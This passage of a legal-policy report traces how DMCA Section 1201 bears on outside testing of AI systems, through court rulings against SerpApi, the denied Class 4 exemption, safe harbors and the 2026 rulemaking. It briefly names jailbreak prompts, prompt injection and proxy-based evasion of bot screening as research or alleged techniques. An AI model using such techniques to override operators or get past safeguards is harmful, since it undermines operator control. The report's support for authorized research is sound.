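Two suits against SerpApi, a company that sends automated searches to Google and sells the results, pose a more serious challenge. Google screens out automated visitors with its SearchGuard system. Reddit sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity, alleging that they got around SearchGuard to collect Reddit posts. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports that Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan let most of Reddit's DMCA claims proceed in July 2026.

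SerpApi argued that SearchGuard could not control access to pages that human visitors could still read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the court rejected this argument, comparing SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that admits residents and keeps others out. The court also accepted that SerpApi had plausibly circumvented the system by using proxy servers and disguising its software. The ruling undercuts the Register's reliance on *CouponCabin*, where the claim failed because another route was available.

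In Google's own suit against SerpApi, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Northern California also found that Google had adequately alleged circumvention, according to PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open*. But she dismissed the complaint in July 2026. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed* quotes her holding that SearchGuard "cannot be said to effectively control access" where search results contain no copyrighted content. For results that do contain it, she found that Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the copyright owners' authority, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*.

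Google amended its complaint, and the judge dismissed what remained on 9 November, as reported in Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google another 21 days to amend, according to Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026).

The Google rulings support the Register's insistence on identifying the copyrighted work that a measure protects. An AI company that owns its programs would not share Google's trouble proving that it had the copyright owner's authority. But it would still have to show that the tester reached one of those programs, and that the measure required her to do something first. SearchGuard makes visitors pass tests before they can enter, whereas an ordinary rate limit does not. A researcher who sends requests at the permitted pace through her own account therefore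 has little reason to worry about these cases. One who disguises automated requests as coming from many human users has more reason to worry than the Register suggested.

The law is also unsettled outside AI. Jenner & Block's *Google’s Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201’s Expansive Reach* describes longstanding splits over which measures Section 1201 protects and what counts as circumventing them. Appeals courts also disagree about whether circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement. According to Loeb & Loeb, Engelmayer did not resolve that disagreement because he found a connection in Reddit's case. The disagreement matters to researchers because, if a court requires the connection, a tester whose use is fair could defeat the claim even if she had circumvented an access control.

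The Register's recommendation does not bind any of these courts. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges interpret federal statutes for themselves and give weight to an agency's reading only to the extent that its reasoning is persuasive. Her analysis of account checks should carry some weight because it follows a line of decided cases. Her views on network addresses and system prompts should carry less, because she called the record on network addresses thin and barely discussed system prompts. An exemption would have given researchers a defense even if they had circumvented an access control, but the recommendation only supports an argument that they did not circumvent one.

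## What the denial left in place and what has been tried since

The supporters of Class 4 did not get their exemption, but they got part of what they wanted. The Hacking Policy Council had also urged the Copyright Office to confirm that common ways of testing AI do not violate Section 1201, and the Register came close to doing so when she explained why she recommended denial.

### A partial win

Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, told people who test AI that they had "cause to celebrate." By their reading, the Office had put three common practices outside Section 1201: opening a new account after a ban, getting around a rate limit, and using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection (feeding a model text that overrides its operator's instructions). A researcher threatened with a Section 1201 lawsuit for doing only these things might have grounds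 to call the threat bogus.

HackerOne took much the same view. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen called the refusal a setback but thought the explanation would give researchers more confidence. That is plausible, because the supporters had complained mainly about fear of the law. A university lawyer who was unsure about Section 1201 in 2023 can now read several pages by the head of the Copyright Office explaining why the section probably does not apply.

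Cohen overstated the point when she wrote that the decision "clearly states" that these methods do not violate Section 1201. The Register had said only that they probably do not, and was least sure about changing network addresses. Cohen also mentioned that banned researchers sometimes use proxy servers, which make a user's traffic appear to come from another address. In Reddit's case against SerpApi, a court has since accepted proxies as part of a plausible circumvention claim. Geiger and Chopra were more careful, writing that researchers who use the common techniques alone "may not be liable."

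To win an exemption, supporters had to argue that their methods might count as circumvention, while hoping to be told that those methods did not. The DVD and Blu-ray licensing groups opposed them, arguing that rate limits and safety filters do not control access to a work. Researchers can now use that argument in their own defense.

### What researchers still risk

Geiger and Chopra warned that Section 1201 probably still forbids researchers whose work is not about security from breaking encryption or digital rights management, the software that restricts how people use digital works. The Register's reasoning about passwords and prompts would not help these researchers, because the statute names decryption as a form of circumvention.

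At the hearing, Michael Ayers described a Blu-ray player with a built-in AI tool for sharpening old films. Suppose the manufacturer has encrypted the tool. A researcher who buys the player may break the encryption to look for security flaws, but the exemption does not let her do it to find out why the tool handles some faces worse than others. She could still play films and compare the pictures without circumvention, but she would have to break the encryption to examine the model itself.

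In that situation Section 1201 could be the main obstacle. The manufacturer cannot ban her from a machine on her own desk, so the Register's chief reason for rejecting Class 4 would not apply. But the supporters had no example of a researcher in this position, and the Register had limited the class to hosted services.

The Register refused to adopt NTIA's broader reading of the security research exemption. That reading would have helped such a researcher, because the owner of the Blu-ray player already meets the exemption's condition that the device be lawfully acquired.

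The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act poses a separate risk that no exemption from Section 1201 can remove. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges under that law for good-faith security research, according to a 2026 CyberScoop report. HackerOne asked the department for a charging policy that would protect independent research on AI trustworthiness. Its *Public Policy* page dates the request to 16 April 2024, the day before the Class 4 hearing.

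Geiger and Chopra wrote after the denial that the department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws. But when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas on changing the rules that affect AI, HackerOne (2025) complained in its response that the charging policy still did not explicitly cover tests for toxic content and other harms unrelated to security.

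A broader charging policy would reassure researchers about federal prosecution, but companies could still sue them. An exemption from Section 1201 would not, for instance, have given Doximity a defense to OpenEvidence's claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment.

Researchers can also still lose their accounts. Four months before the denial, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers and offer bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), but that AI safety researchers did not yet have the same support.

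Researchers may also lack legal protection when they share their results. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw in a model that several companies use may want to warn all of them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 broadly protects organizations that share information for cybersecurity purposes. Geiger and Chopra doubted that this protection extends to findings about discrimination or inaccuracy, and they suggested raising the issue when Congress considered renewing the act.

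### Asking the companies for permission

With no exemption available, HackerOne returned to voluntary promises, which Longpre and colleagues had proposed in 2024. It launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), the framework gives companies and researchers a shared standard for authorizing good-faith tests of AI systems and protecting the people who run them. CyberScoop compared it to the Justice Department's policy on security research, extended to cover AI safety and unintended model behavior.

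Authorization protects testers from several risks. A company that owns its software and has agreed to a test would struggle to sue the tester under Section 1201. Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also depends on whether a person had authorization to use a computer. A company that has approved a test in advance also has less reason to close the tester's account. An exemption would have addressed only the Section 1201 risk.

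The obvious weakness of such a framework is that companies have to agree to it, and those most hostile to outside testing have the least reason to do so. An exemption would have applied to them without their consent. Permission may also be insufficient when the business that invites the test did not build the model, as in the situation Cohen had described at the hearing, because that business cannot promise that the developer will not sue.

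Other work since the denial has concerned what happens after someone finds a flaw. Geiger and Chopra observed that companies' reporting policies generally cover only security, so a researcher with evidence of discrimination may have no official channel for reporting it.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) described a proposal by AI policy experts for a new system for third parties to report and track flaws in AI. The experts modeled it on "white-hat" hacking, in which outsiders look for security holes so they can be fixed. HackerOne, whose business depends on such hacking, supported the idea after taking part in a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets backed a paper on the subject and argued that companies could adapt the methods they already use to manage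 security vulnerabilities.

A reporting system could make good faith easier to judge, because a company would have a record of what a researcher told it and when. But it might not protect researchers during testing, when a company is most likely to mistake them for abusers.

### The tenth rulemaking

The next chance to ask for an exemption came in 2026, when the Copyright Office opened the tenth rulemaking on 9 June and set 24 August as the deadline for petitions. The Office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). In a notice of 28 October, it announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. It sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, including the medical device exemption. The renewed exemptions will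 run from October 2027 to October 2030.

In *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, Gayed (2026) counted 25 petitions for new or broader exemptions. He mentions classes on captioning, disc playback, smart televisions and repair, and two on video games. None of these six concerns AI testing, but one of the other four classes might.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among the exemptions up for renewal, and Gayed confirms that the Office intends to keep it in its current form. The simplified renewal process does not allow changes in wording. Under the June notice, anyone who wanted the security research exemption to cover bias had to file a separate petition to expand it. If the Office agreed to renew the original exemption, it would consider only the proposed expansion.

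That procedure offered a way around one of the Register's 2024 objections to NTIA's reading, which was that no party had asked for it. Unless one of the ten classes covers such a change or creates a new exemption for AI research, the gap between security testing and bias testing will probably remain until October 2030.

Renewing an exemption is much easier than winning a new one. A petitioner usually needs only a paragraph or two and a signed declaration that the earlier evidence is still reliable. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, Weinberg described asking the Office to renew an exemption that lets people use other companies' materials in their 3D printers. Nobody opposed the request, and the Office announced that it intended to grant it. An exemption for AI research would have to go through three rounds of comments and then hearings, as Class 4 did.

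One of the renewed exemptions does concern AI. It lets researchers at nonprofit universities break digital locks on films and books to analyze them with computers. Gayed reports that the Office, responding to a publishers' association, confirmed that they may do this to compile training data for AI models. So a university researcher can have an exemption for building an AI model but not for testing one for bias. This difference makes some sense because copying an encrypted film or e-book usually requires breaking a lock, while typing prompts into a chatbot probably does not.

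The medical device dispute shows what kind of evidence the Office finds persuasive. Trimedx, which asked for renewal, described a repair in which locks kept it from the software keys it needed, so it had to choose between paying the manufacturer's inflated price and leaving the device out of use. AdvaMed, a trade association that opposed renewal, filed sworn declarations from device executives, and the Office decided that this new evidence might make the old record unreliable. The supporters of Class 4 never produced an example like Trimedx's that tied a particular lock to a particular piece of lost research.

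Supporters of a new petition for AI research would also have to submit their evidence earlier than in 2024, when the academics' comment, the safe harbor paper and Longpre's account of his lab all came in the reply round or later. The Office wants supporters to present their complete case in the first round of comments, due on 7 December 2026. That case would have to explain how Section 1201, and not only the terms of service, had stopped the research. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. The June notice bars new evidence from the replies and every later stage, including the hearings.

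Congress may change who controls the exemption process. The House passed H.R. 6028 by voice vote in June 2026. The bill would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office, transfer several powers to the Register, and have the President appoint the Register with the Senate's consent. In *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, republished by Techdirt, Mullin (2026) urged the Senate to reject the bill.
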